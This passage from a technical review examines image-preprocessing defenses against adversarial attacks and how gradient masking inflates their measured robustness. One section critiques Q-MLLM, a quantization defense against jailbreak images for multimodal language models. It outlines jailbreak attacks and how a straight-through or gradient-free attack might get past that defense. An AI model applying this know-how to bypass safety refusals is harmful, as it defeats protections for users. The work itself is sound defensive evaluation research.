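| ResNet-50, CRDR HR | 34.50 | 21.18 | 7.98 |
| ResNet-50, MRIC LR | 26.68 | 12.20 | 2.90 |
| ResNet-50, MRIC HR | 39.00 | 21.10 | 6.40 |
| ViT, Hyperprior | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ViT, HiFiC | 10.06 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| ViT, ELIC | 14.12 | 2.38 | 0.10 |
| ViT, CRDR LR | 14.44 | 6.98 | 2.16 |
| ViT, CRDR HR | 27.28 | 13.86 | 2.46 |

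The high-realism version in each pair did better with both classifiers and at every budget. But at a budget of 16/255, accuracy with the high-realism versions was only 0.16% to 7.98%.

### How well the pairs are matched

Besides realism, Hyperprior and HiFiC differ in how much they reduce the classifier's accuracy. The ResNet-50 has about 81% accuracy without a codec. Hyperprior, at the quality setting tested, lowers this by 2 points, while HiFiC lowers it by 19. HiFiC therefore seems to discard much more of each image, which could explain some or all of the difference between 0.02% and 6.65%.

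ELIC is a better match for HiFiC, since the two have almost the same bit rate and clean accuracy. At 4/255, ELIC did better than HiFiC with both classifiers, although it was not trained for realism. HiFiC was ahead by less than 2 points at the larger budgets. These results conflict with the paper's statement that ELIC consistently does worse than high-realism codecs. The group's earlier tests on Imagenette were also mixed. Under white-box PGD at 8/255, the ResNet-50 kept 32.1% accuracy with ELIC and 21.6% with HiFiC, but HiFiC did much better against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

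CRDR and MRIC give the best evidence for the hypothesis. In MRIC, the realism setting affects only the decoder, so both versions decode the same code, and the encoder has removed the same part of the attacker's change. Any advantage must come from how the decoder reconstructs the image and how the classifier responds to it.

Part of the high-realism version's advantage exists before any attack. With CRDR, the ResNet-50 classifies 46.02% of clean images correctly at low realism and 61.72% at high realism. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy corrects for this difference, and the gap narrows but remains. At 8/255, the low-realism version kept 19% of its clean accuracy and the high-realism version kept 34%. For MRIC, the shares were 23% and 33%.

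### More PGD steps

Räber and colleagues also ran white-box PGD for up to 400 steps on 5,000 images. These are the results for CRDR and the ResNet-50.

| Steps | LR, 4/255 | HR, 4/255 | LR, 8/255 | HR, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

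The 21.18% accuracy in the main comparison, which came from the borrowed-realism attack, is therefore far too high as an estimate of robustness at 8/255. White-box PGD with 400 steps lowered accuracy to 6.46%, and accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. At 4/255, it had nearly leveled off at about 19%. The longer runs did not include HiFiC, MRIC or ELIC, so the white-box results for those codecs come from 10 steps.

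The high-realism version remained more robust under the stronger attack. After 400 steps at 4/255, it kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low-realism version kept 17%. At 8/255, they kept 10% and 3%. With 5,000 images, these gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

But each figure is only an upper bound, so the difference between two figures does not bound the true gap. Realism may make the classifier more robust, or it may make PGD less effective. The researchers ran several tests to distinguish between these explanations.

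### Tests for gradient masking

Hyperprior shows gradient masking most clearly. White-box PGD at 8/255 left the ResNet-50's accuracy unchanged, although an attacker who ignored the codec reduced it to 27.16%. When Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient with a random vector and ran 400 steps, accuracy was 78.74%, compared with 79.18% for the original gradient. A rounding step that returns a gradient of zero would produce similar numbers. The test can detect a gradient that contains no useful information, but it does not measure how much is missing from gradients that contain some, as CRDR's clearly do.

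The researchers also relied on attacks with large budgets. They reason that raising ε does not change how much masking there is, so if an attack succeeds at a high ε, the accuracy that remains at a lower ε is probably genuine. With 400 steps at 16/255, high-realism CRDR kept only 1.30% accuracy, so the gradients do lead to adversarial examples when the budget is large enough. But a large budget also allows many more adversarial examples, and a crude search may find those while missing the few within a small budget. This happened with JPEG in the same study. PGD with 10 steps left only 2.86% accuracy at 16/255, but at 4/255 it missed many adversarial examples that PGD with 400 steps found.

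Masking can also make the loss surface jagged. Räber and colleagues plotted the loss around attacked images and measured its standard deviation, which was 0.0544 for the undefended classifier, 0.3343 for low-realism CRDR and 0.3156 for high-realism CRDR. On this measure, both versions of CRDR are about six times as rough as the classifier alone, and higher realism does not increase the roughness. The plots show successful attacks, but the open question is about the images on which the attack failed. A smooth surface does not rule out masking either, because the loss is perfectly flat inside a quantizer's cell.

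If CRDR's own gradients were badly masked, an attack using other gradients should easily beat white-box PGD, but at 8/255 none beat it by more than 3 points. The alternatives may have been weak, however, because a poor substitute can also make an attack fail, and a small U-Net may not predict how an invented texture will change. At 16/255 the U-Net attack did better, reducing accuracy to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for white-box PGD. Räber and colleagues interpret this as increased masking, but the U-Net attack also took ten times as many steps, and white-box PGD reduced accuracy to 1.30% when run for 400 steps. The comparison includes no gradient-free attack of the kind that broke thermometer encoding.

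The borrowed-realism attack suggests that the realistic codecs add a small amount of masking. Against low-realism CRDR, the codec's own gradients worked best. Against high-realism CRDR, gradients from a less realistic setting worked better than its own, reducing the ResNet-50's accuracy to 21.18% instead of 24.32% and the ViT's to 13.86% instead of 17.02%. Gradients from a less realistic setting also worked better against high-realism MRIC, but by less than 1 point. These differences are too small to explain the whole gap between the versions, but they are some evidence against the claim that realism adds no masking.

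Running CRDR several times in a row gave a similar result. The best attack on the strongest such defense computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defense used. The researchers conclude that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking". In their abstract, they state less cautiously that the robustness is not due to masking.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Räber and colleagues put CRDR, at high quality and high realism, in front of eleven adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and it made all of them less accurate. At 4/255, the networks were 58% to 71% accurate without the codec and 4 to 6 points less accurate with it. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression discards features these networks rely on, or that the networks have become too specialized in clean images and PGD noise. The result is evidence that realism doesn't remove adversarial changes in general, since a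 realistic codec should then also help classifiers that are already robust.

An ordinary ResNet-50 behind high-realism CRDR had 62% accuracy on clean images and 19% after a 400-step attack at 4/255. The eleven adversarially trained networks did much better on both, though the comparison is not exact because they have newer or larger architectures.

### Revised claims and diffusion-based defenses

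Räber and colleagues had made broader claims in April 2025 in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, which reported that learned codecs beat JPEG, remained substantially effective against white-box attacks, and became much stronger when applied repeatedly. With five rounds of JPEG, accuracy on Imagenette was above 90% at 8/255. A few months later, in *Keep It Real*, the same group attributed most of the benefit of repeated compression to masking, and the remaining robustness to realism rather than compression itself. Stronger attacks led to this change, so further attacks could lower the numbers again.

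The most realistic codecs use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Räber and colleagues left these codecs out because they require too much computation, but tested a diffusion-based purifier, a defense that adds noise to an image and uses the model to remove it along with the attacker's changes. They attacked 64 correctly classified images at 8/255 with 100 steps of PGD and EOT. Average accuracy was about 28% late in the attack, and the classifier labeled 14% of the images correctly at every step. A U-Net attack on the same kind of purifier had no effect because the U-Net failed to learn the model's highly variable output.

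Purifiers and realistic codecs are both based on the theory that returning an image to the range of natural photographs removes the attack. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reject this theory for purifiers, arguing that a gradient attack can steer the diffusion model itself, so that the output no longer has to be faithful to the input. In a presentation of the work, Kassis reports that correcting errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients greatly reduced the measured robustness, and that low-frequency perturbations broke the defense completely. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) trace other overestimates of robustness to EOT, because averaging gradients over all the random draws can hide the draws that are easiest to attack.

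These results do not carry over directly to the codecs that Räber and colleagues tested, which are deterministic and run once, whereas purifiers are random and take many steps. EOT is therefore unnecessary against these codecs, and PGD takes much less computation. Low-frequency perturbations are a more obvious threat, since a codec has to preserve coarse structure to reproduce the image. Räber and colleagues last revised their paper in November 2025, and nobody appears to have published such an attack on realistic codecs or an independent replication of the paper's results.

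## Vector quantization in models that read images and text

The rounding step inside a learned codec handles one number at a time. Vector quantization replaces a whole list of numbers at once. An encoder network turns an image into a fixed number of vectors, often one for each patch. The quantizer then replaces every vector with the nearest entry of a codebook that the designers fitted during training:

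g(h) = eₖ, where k is the index that makes ‖h − eₖ‖ smallest.

Here h is the encoder's vector and e₁, e₂ and so on are the codewords. The rest of the system receives only codewords, so an image becomes a sequence of items from a fixed list, like the words in a sentence. Researchers call the encoder and quantizer together an image tokenizer, and each item in the sequence a token.

The idea of using vector quantization as a defense is older than its use in language models. Dong (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, quantized image patches and argued that clean and attacked images end up very close together, so the classifier treats them almost identically. *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* (2022) makes the strictest version of this argument, that if a change to the image leaves the codewords the same, everything computed from them also stays the same. This is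 certain, but how often an attacker's change leaves the codewords the same depends on the encoder.

### Three codewords in two dimensions

Suppose the encoder describes a patch with two numbers, and the codebook contains e₁ = (0, 0), e₂ = (1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 1). For h = (0.4, 0.3), the squared distances to the codewords are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, so the quantizer outputs e₁. It also outputs e₁ for (0.45, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.35). Small changes to h in any direction leave the output unchanged, so the quantizer's Jacobian at h is a 2×2 matrix of zeros.

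The cell of e₁ ends where another codeword becomes equally close. The distance from h to the edge shared with a codeword e′ is

(‖h − e′‖² − ‖h − e₁‖²) / (2·‖e′ − e₁‖),

which gives 0.1 for e₂ and 0.2 for e₃. No movement of h shorter than 0.1 can change the output. At (0.49, 0.3) the quantizer still outputs e₁, but at (0.51, 0.3) it outputs e₂. A movement of 0.02 has then produced a jump of length 1, and at the edge itself the derivative is undefined.

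Let the loss of the model behind the quantizer be L(z) = 2z₁ − z₂, with gradient (2, −1). The chain rule multiplies this gradient by the matrix of zeros, so the encoder receives a zero gradient. The straight-through method instead passes (2, −1) to the encoder. A step of 0.06 times this gradient moves h to (0.52, 0.24). The quantizer then outputs e₂, and the loss rises from 0 to 2.

However, the attacker changes pixels, and the encoder determines how far those changes move h. When a preprocessor rounds pixel values directly, a budget of ε moves each value by at most ε, but an encoder can move the numbers in h by more than that. Suppose the first number in h is a weighted sum of 1,000 pixel values with weights of average size 0.02. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues then applies, and changing every pixel value by two brightness steps out of 256 can move the sum by about 0.16,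 which is enough to cross the edge at a distance of 0.1. A wide cell therefore protects the model only if the encoder does not amplify the attacker's change.

### A substitute that comes with the model

Like the developers of learned codecs, the designers of these models need a substitute for the zero derivative during training, and they usually choose the straight-through gradient. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024), for example, uses it, and Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, describe training the encoder and codebook together with straight-through updates. An attacker who knows the training method therefore already has a substitute gradient.

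Training often includes two extra loss terms that tend to make the identity a better approximation of g. One moves each codeword toward the vectors assigned to it, and the other (the commitment loss) moves the vectors toward their codewords, so both shrink the distance between h and g(h). They may also add some real robustness, since a vector close to its codeword is usually further from the edge of its cell.

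### Q-MLLM

In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed vector quantization to protect multimodal language models, which take both images and text. Designers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a suitably altered image can undo the refusal. Zhao and colleagues attribute this weakness to the continuous vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model, and argue that quantizing them blocks the gradient path an attacker needs.

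Their system uses CLIP, an image encoder, to turn each image into 576 patch vectors and one summary vector. A linear layer converts these to the format of the language model. The system then replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 codewords and passes these codewords to the language model together with the text. It replaces the summary vector with the nearest of 128 codewords in a second codebook, which it uses to detect harmful images. To set up this detector, the researchers ran 50 images from each harmful category and 500 neutral ones through the system. If more than 60% of the images assigned to a codeword belonged to one harmful category, the system refuses every later image that receives that codeword.

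Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients. They consider two kinds of attack: an altered image with a harmful text request, and a harmful image with an innocent request. For the first kind they used four existing attacks. ImgJP and VAA optimize the image with gradients, on 520 and 40 harmful requests respectively. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench use no gradients and put the harmful content into the image as written words or generated scenes. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, as judged by GPT-4o. ETA, which screens both images and answers, had the best average among the rival defenses.

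| Model | ImgJP, ε = 8 | ImgJP, ε = 16 | ImgJP, no limit | VAA, no limit | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with ETA | 96.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 84.1 |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 53.7 | 33.2 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 66.4 |
| InstructBLIP, quantized | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 87.8 |

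The headline average of 98.4% counts ImgJP three times. The single failure under VAA is weak evidence about quantization, because the model also answered that request without an image. The comparison with LLaVA-1.5 is slightly uneven. Zhao and colleagues list Llama 2 as the language model in Q-MLLM-7B and Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5, and the two may differ in how readily they refuse. The InstructBLIP pair is more closely matched, and the effect under ImgJP is equally large there.

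Q-MLLM-7B refused an average of 75.9% of innocent requests paired with harmful images, compared with 66.8% for the next best system and 1.0% for LLaVA-1.5. It wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral images. The harmful images were not optimized against the model, so the result reflects the detector, not a blocked gradient. Zhao and colleagues report no test in which an attacker altered a harmful image to move its summary vector into a neutral cell.

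Q-MLLM-7B lost little performance in ordinary use. It scored 66.2% on a set of science questions, compared with 61.2% for LLaVA-1.5, but about 4 to 6 points lower than LLaVA-1.5 on a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

### The loss curves

To explain the perfect scores under ImgJP, Zhao and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss over 2,000 iterations for one harmful request, with no limit on the change to the image. A lower loss means the model is closer to complying. On LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell below 50 after 500 iterations. On Q-MLLM, with steps of 1/255, it fell for about 250 iterations and then stayed level. With steps of 4/255, it changed more and took about 500 iterations to settle. With steps of 0.5/255, it hardly moved and settled at a much higher value.

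Zhao and colleagues read these curves as evidence of robustness. They argue that the quantizer stops the gradient and that small steps fail because they never move a vector out of its cell. Both parts of this explanation fit the curves poorly. If the gradient were exactly zero, the loss would be flat from the first iteration, but it fell for 250 iterations, so some signal seems to have reached the pixels. They do not explain how the attack computed this signal.

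A small step size alone cannot keep the attack stuck either. At 0.5/255 per step, 2,000 steps in a consistent direction would move a pixel by almost four times its range. Small steps fail to add up only if the gradient is zero or keeps changing direction, both of which are symptoms of a poor gradient. The curves are therefore what one would expect if the attack lacked useful directions. They also fit a model with few or no adversarial images left to find, and the plots don't show which explanation is correct.

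The perfect score against attacks that could change the image without limit deserves the same caution. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an unlimited attack as one of their warning signs. For a classifier, such a failure is strong evidence that the attack is faulty. The evidence is weaker here because the harmful request is in the text, and there may be no image that makes the model comply. Still, Q-MLLM-7B refused every request from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench when it received them as text alone, and complied with about 3.5% when they came with images. Some images do weaken its refusals, but the gradient attacks found none that did, even though they could have produced any image. This suggests that the attacks were faulty but does not prove it, because the tests used different requests.

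### The missing attack

Zhao and colleagues report no attack that deliberately uses a differentiable substitute for the quantizer, and they do not cite Athalye and colleagues. Yet they needed such a substitute to train their own model, and they write that they used "a gradient approximation technique", which they do not name, to train through the choice of codewords. They also credit a "stop-gradient operation" with blocking the attacker, but in their equations this operation appears only in the two training losses that draw vectors and codewords together. The usual implementation of the straight-through gradient uses a stop-gradient to let the gradient pass through the quantizer.

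They did not test gradient-free optimization either, and they state that they cannot guarantee robustness against random search. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the attacker can use only 16,000 patch codewords. But 576 patches with 16,000 options each allow about 10²⁴²² sequences. There may be many that no real image can produce, but their number cannot be calculated from the codebook size alone.

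Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of model in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They found that replacing the image tokenizer with a learned differentiable approximation made gradient attacks possible again, but the resulting images worked less well, or not at all, with the real tokenizer. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of Q-MLLM, so its robustness is neither confirmed nor refuted.

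### Separating the cells from the gradient

Quantization could protect a model in two ways that do not depend on the attacker's method, unlike a blocked gradient, which helps only until the attacker finds a way around it. First, some changes to the image leave every vector in its cell and so have no effect. Second, the language model can receive only combinations of codewords, which rules out the finely tuned vectors that an attacker could feed to a continuous model.

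Training two versions of the same model, one with the quantizer and one without, would help separate these effects. The attack on the quantized version would run the real quantizer forward and use the straight-through gradient, while the attack on the other version would use its ordinary gradient with the same budget. If the quantized version loses its advantage, the advantage came from the blocked gradient. Any advantage that remains may be real, and a gradient-free attack can check whether the straight-through gradient was just a bad substitute. For Q-MLLM, the experiment would compare the share of harmful requests each version refuses.

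Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the first half of this experiment on other systems. They attacked FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text, and UniTok, a tokenizer that they tested both as a classifier and inside a language model. They used AutoAttack with a straight-through gradient for classification, and a combination of three attacks on the whole system for the language model. They then retrained only the encoders, using attacks with a budget of 8/255, to keep an attacked image's vectors close to the original ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

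| System and test | Original, no attack | Original, 2/255 | Original, 4/255 | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, 2/255 | Retrained, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, Imagenette | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 48.8 |
| FuseLIP, Caltech101 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 51.6 | 32.8 |
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| UniTok language model, questions about photographs | 73.2 | 14.4 | 8.5 | 62.7 | 52.4 | 46.6 |

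The study has no matching models without quantizers, but the original classifiers' accuracy falls to almost zero at 2/255, so quantization alone can have helped very little. These systems were not designed as defenses, and their codebooks differ from those in Q-MLLM, so the results do not directly apply to it.

### How many tokens change

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many of the 128 tokens that FuseLIP uses to describe an image changed under attack. Their attack ignores labels and pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions. It needs no gradient through the quantizer because it works entirely on the encoder in front of it. At 4/255, even the attacks that failed to change the label altered 125 or 126 tokens on average. At 2/255, failed attacks on the smaller of two FuseLIP models altered 77. The argument that small changes stay within their cells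 therefore does not hold for these encoders.

After retraining with a budget of 8/255, the same attack changed no tokens. The cells help here because the output stays exactly the same when the encoder's vectors barely move. But this protection covers only the perturbations that this attack finds. AutoAttack, which targets the predicted label, still lowered the retrained FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette by about 21 points at 2/255, which it can only have done by changing tokens.

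The choice of attack matters just as much before retraining. At 2/255, the larger FuseLIP model kept 70.5% accuracy on Imagenette under the attack on the vectors, but 2.6% under AutoAttack.

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why a count of changed tokens is a poor measure of harm. The paper compares two attacks on MedITok, a tokenizer for medical images. Both push vectors across the edges of their cells, but one stops pushing a vector once its token has changed. The paper measures how well a simple classifier could still separate healthy from diseased cases using the quantized vectors, scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

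| Attack on MedITok | Tokens changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.919 |
| Stops after crossing the edge | 99.3% | 0.868 |
| Keeps pushing | 98.6% | 0.239 |

Crossing an edge usually leads to a neighboring codeword, which the classifier often treats in much the same way. The harm comes from moving on to distant codewords. The result was similar for LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that uses MedITok. With a larger budget, the attack that keeps pushing past the edge left 1% of the model's answers correct, while the one that stops after crossing left 98% correct, although both changed nearly every token. This test covered only 99 answers.

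Loughzali and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so the budgets in this study are smaller than they look. The 2/255 budget used for the numbers in the table is a single brightness step.

They also tested whether several defenses for tokenizers survive an attack with a usable gradient. Retraining the encoder, the decoder or both had produced AUCs between 0.858 and 0.996 against attacks computed on the undefended system, when a classifier judged the decoded images. A straight-through attack on the defended system reduced these to about zero for all three tokenizers with learned codebooks. The researchers conclude that the gains had come from obfuscated gradients. A tokenizer that rounds each number separately kept AUCs between 0.014 and 0.781 on two of the three datasets. This could be because it has some real robustness or because the substitute gradient suits its quantizer badly.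 The results can't distinguish the two explanations, since each test used 128 images and the study gives no confidence intervals.

Another defense adds noise at the quantizer and takes a majority vote, which makes it possible to prove that the answer will not change within a certain radius. With the tokenizer that rounds separately, Loughzali and colleagues could certify at least 98% of the images on two datasets, but accuracy on those datasets was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

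## What the cases share, and why misclassified inputs remain nearby

The table compares the seven cases. Except in the last row, the percentages are accuracy on attacked images.

| Defense | What breaks the derivative | Substitute in the later attack | First reported | Measured later | Real gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 levels, CIFAR-10 | Rounding of pixel values | Soft rounding | 44.8% | 6.7% | 2.5 points; much more on MNIST |
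| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Thresholds | Clipped ramps | 79% | 30%; about 8% under a gradient-free attack | None; adversarial training alone kept more |
| JPEG, ImageNet | Rounding of coefficients | Smooth version of rounding | 61.5% | 0.3% | Almost none |
| Total variation minimization and quilting, ImageNet | External solver; search for the nearest patch | Probably the identity, with EOT | Over 60% | 0% | None found |
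| Barrage of random transforms | Some of its steps, such as JPEG | Exact derivatives where possible, trained networks elsewhere | 36%; 52% for a rebuilt version | 25% for the rebuilt version | Unknown |
| Realistic learned codec (CRDR), ImageNet, 8/255 | Rounding of the code | Not specified; probably a slope of 1 | 21% | 6% | Possibly some, mainly at smaller budgets |
| Q-MLLM | Choice of the nearest codeword | None reported | 98.4% of harmful requests refused | No independent test | Unknown |

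The two accuracy columns are not controlled comparisons. The first figures for rounding and JPEG come from attackers who did not know about the preprocessor, and some rows combine tests on different networks or with different budgets. But in all six cases with a later test, a better attack found many misclassified inputs that the first attack had missed.

### The inputs that the composite classifier gets wrong

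Take a clean image x with true label y, and let E be the set of inputs that the base classifier f gets wrong:

E = { z : f(z) ≠ y }.

The composite classifier gets an input x′ wrong exactly when g(x′) is in E. Its errors therefore form the set

g⁻¹(E) = { x′ : g(x′) ∈ E },

which mathematicians call the preimage of E under g. An attack with budget ε can succeed exactly when this set contains a point within ε of x.

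The condition depends only on the outputs of g, not on its derivative. For example, the stop_gradient trick changes the derivative reported for a rounding step, but the composite classifier still misclassifies the same inputs.

A preprocessor can both remove errors and create them. The defense repairs an input x′ if f mislabels x′ but labels g(x′) correctly, and it creates a new adversarial example if f labels x′ correctly but mislabels g(x′). Tests that start from images that fool the undefended network, as many early tests of rounding and JPEG did, can detect only the repairs.

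When the preprocessor is random, each input has some probability of being misclassified, and the attacker looks for a nearby input where that probability is high.

### Inputs that preprocessing leaves unchanged

Suppose g is idempotent, and f misclassifies some output x′ of g that lies within ε of x. Then the composite classifier also misclassifies x′.

*Proof.* Since x′ is an output of g, there is some u with x′ = g(u). Then g(x′) = g(g(u)) = g(u) = x′, so f(g(x′)) = f(x′) ≠ y.

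An input x′ is a fixed point of the preprocessor g if g(x′) = x′. If the classifier mislabels a fixed point, preprocessing cannot correct the error because it leaves the input unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues turned this observation into an attack on preprocessors that run an optimization loop. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs are all fixed points of g, so g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and searches over z instead of images. The composite classifier's output is then f(h(z)), whose gradient the attacker can compute exactly without a substitute for g. The images h(z) must still stay within the budget.

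Defense-GAN replaces an incoming image with the closest one that a trained image generator can produce, so it should leave the generator's own images unchanged. Athalye and colleagues report that the principle behind this defense has 0% accuracy under attack, but the actual system kept 55% accuracy on MNIST because imperfections made the theoretically optimal attack fail. One possible imperfection is that the search for the closest image doesn't return the input even when the generator can produce it exactly.

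Rounding pixel values is exactly idempotent, because every level rounds to itself. But the proof also requires a misclassified output within the budget, and coarse rounding leaves few outputs there. With 32 levels, about 8 brightness steps apart, and a budget of 8/255, nearly every value has two levels within reach, which gives the attacker a vast number of fixed points to choose from. With 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart, each value in an ordinary 8-bit image has exactly one level within 8 steps, so the only fixed point within the budget is the rounded clean image, which the classifier usually gets right. With 8 levels, there is usually no fixed point within the budget. An attacker can still defeat coarse rounding by pushing values just across a rounding boundary, because g(x′) can be in E even if x′ is not a fixed point.

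JPEG is approximately idempotent. After one round, every coefficient is a multiple of its entry in the quantization table, so rounding it again would change nothing if the decoder preserved it exactly. But the decoder rounds pixel values to whole numbers. This moves each pixel value by up to 0.5 and, if the rounding errors are independent, each coefficient typically by about 0.3. With a table entry of 5, a coefficient would have to move by 2.5 to round to a different multiple, which practically never happens. At quality 100, where every entry is 1, it only has to move by 0.5, and about one coefficient in twelve changes. Clipping the pixel values and enlarging the color channels can also add small differences.

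JPEG's fixed points can also be close together. At quality 50, changing the coefficient of a single horizontal wave by one quantization step changes pixels by at most 1.6 brightness levels, so an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can reach other approximate fixed points if the image is already a decoded JPEG of the same quality. An image that survives one round of compression should mostly survive further rounds. This fits the result of Räber and colleagues, who broke a defense of 50 JPEG rounds using gradients through only one round.

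The other preprocessors meet the condition less well, or not at all:

- **Thermometer encoding** turns an image into a list of zeros and ones, which the attacker cannot submit as an image.
- **Total variation minimization** smooths the image further each time. In the four-pixel example, a second pass with the same mask reduces the edge from 0.555 to 0.51.
- **Quilting** with the single nearest patch would be idempotent if the patches did not overlap. The seams create new patches that are not in the bank, so a second pass may choose differently.
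- **Random transforms** such as noise or a swirl change the image again each time.
- **Learned codecs** round their codes idempotently, but encoding a reconstructed image need not produce the same code as before.
- **Vector quantizers** map each codeword to itself, but the attacker controls pixels and has to find an image that the encoder sends to the desired codewords.

### Errors with a margin

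A second argument works even if g is not idempotent. If g moves x′ by at most η, and f misclassifies every input within η of x′, then the composite classifier misclassifies x′.

*Proof.* By assumption, g(x′) lies within η of x′, so f misclassifies it.

If the preprocessor is random and η is a limit on every draw, the composite classifier is wrong on every draw.

If the boundary between the two classes is flat and lies a distance d from x, an attack that moves d + η in the right direction ends at the required depth η inside the wrong class. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified nearly all images at a budget of 2/255, so d is at most 2 brightness steps for most of them. Rounding to 32 levels moves a value by at most about 4 steps. With a flat boundary, a budget of about 6/255 would therefore be enough to defeat the rounding on most images.

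The margin also explains why preprocessing often repairs images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which normally stop just past the boundary.

With 8 levels, rounding can move a value by 18 steps. The proof covers the worst case, in which all the rounding errors oppose the attack, so it would require a margin far beyond the usual budget. In a linear model with 3,072 equal weights and evenly spread pixel values, the errors mostly cancel. Their typical combined effect is the same as moving every value by only 0.2 steps against the attack, so the attacker would need to go a fraction of a step further instead of 18. Real networks are not linear over such distances, so coarse rounding can help more than this calculation suggests.

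More generally, the preprocessor is likely to leave many errors in place. To stay accurate on ordinary images, the base classifier has to be robust to the changes that g makes to them. If it is also robust to similar changes around an attacked image, it will keep the wrong label there, just as it keeps the right label on a clean image. A theorem by Gao and colleagues formalizes this conflict between robustness to the preprocessor's changes and correcting errors, for random preprocessors in a simple model.

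The margin argument applies best to preprocessors that change the image little, such as fine rounding and high-quality JPEG. Quilting, the barrage and realistic codecs can change an image far more than the attacker is allowed to, so η is too large for the proof to be useful. A large η leaves some robustness possible but is not evidence of it. Realistic codecs are among the few cases where some robustness may remain.

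### When preprocessing removes the errors

Suppose g returns the same gray image for every input. It is idempotent, but its only fixed point is far from almost every clean image, so the fixed-point argument does not apply. No attack can change the output, whatever the budget. But with ten equally common classes, the system labels only 10% of images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

A slightly better preprocessor would replace each image with the nearest of several templates. An attack would fail on an image if no perturbation within the budget could change its nearest template. If the data cluster tightly around the templates, this preprocessor protects most images and still gives the classifier enough information to be accurate.

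A preprocessor protects x if it maps every image within ε of x to an input that f labels correctly. Rounding pixels to black or white does this for most MNIST images when ε is small. Chen and colleagues take their certificates as proof that preprocessing that masks gradients can be robust for some simple data distributions. A zero gradient therefore does not prove that a defense is broken, since it can appear either because an attack lacks information or because no perturbation within ε can change the output.

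### Clean accuracy and robustness

Most image data do not form such tight groups, so codewords far enough apart to resist an attacker represent the images poorly. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that rounding is unlikely to help a base classifier with poor robustness, except on very simple data. They expect the same reasoning to apply to preprocessors that work on patches.

The number of pixels makes the problem worse. Suppose that pixel values are evenly spread and independent, and that cell boundaries are a distance w apart. The attacker cannot change a value's codeword with probability 1 − 2ε/w. For an image with n values, the probability that the attacker cannot change any codeword is

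(1 − 2ε/w)ⁿ.

With black-and-white rounding (w = 1) and a budget of one brightness step, the chance that no allowed change alters the rounded result is 0.992 for one value. For all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 3 in 100 billion. For an even chance of complete protection at a budget of 8/255, the cells would have to be about 280 times as wide as the whole brightness range. No cell boundary would then fall within the range, so g would give the same output for every image.

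This shows that wide cells cannot protect an image with thousands of values unless those values also avoid the cell edges, as they do in MNIST. It does not estimate robust accuracy, because a classifier can tolerate some changed codewords and real pixel values are neither evenly spread nor independent.

Other preprocessors show the same tradeoff. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) purifies an image by searching its neighborhood for a more typical one. It looks for the image that a network trained to remove noise reconstructs with the smallest average error after noise is added. A larger search radius lets the purifier remove more of the attack, but it also moves clean images further. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the radius as an ℓ2 distance.

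| Search radius | No attack | PGD, purifier ignored | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

The largest radius lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raises accuracy under BPDA by 21 points. Some of that gain may be masking, because the attack substitutes the identity for the purifier, and the identity becomes a worse approximation as the purifier moves images further. The test cannot separate this effect from real robustness. When the attacker ignores the purifier, accuracy falls slightly as the radius grows, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have chosen the smallest radius, which has the lowest accuracy under BPDA.

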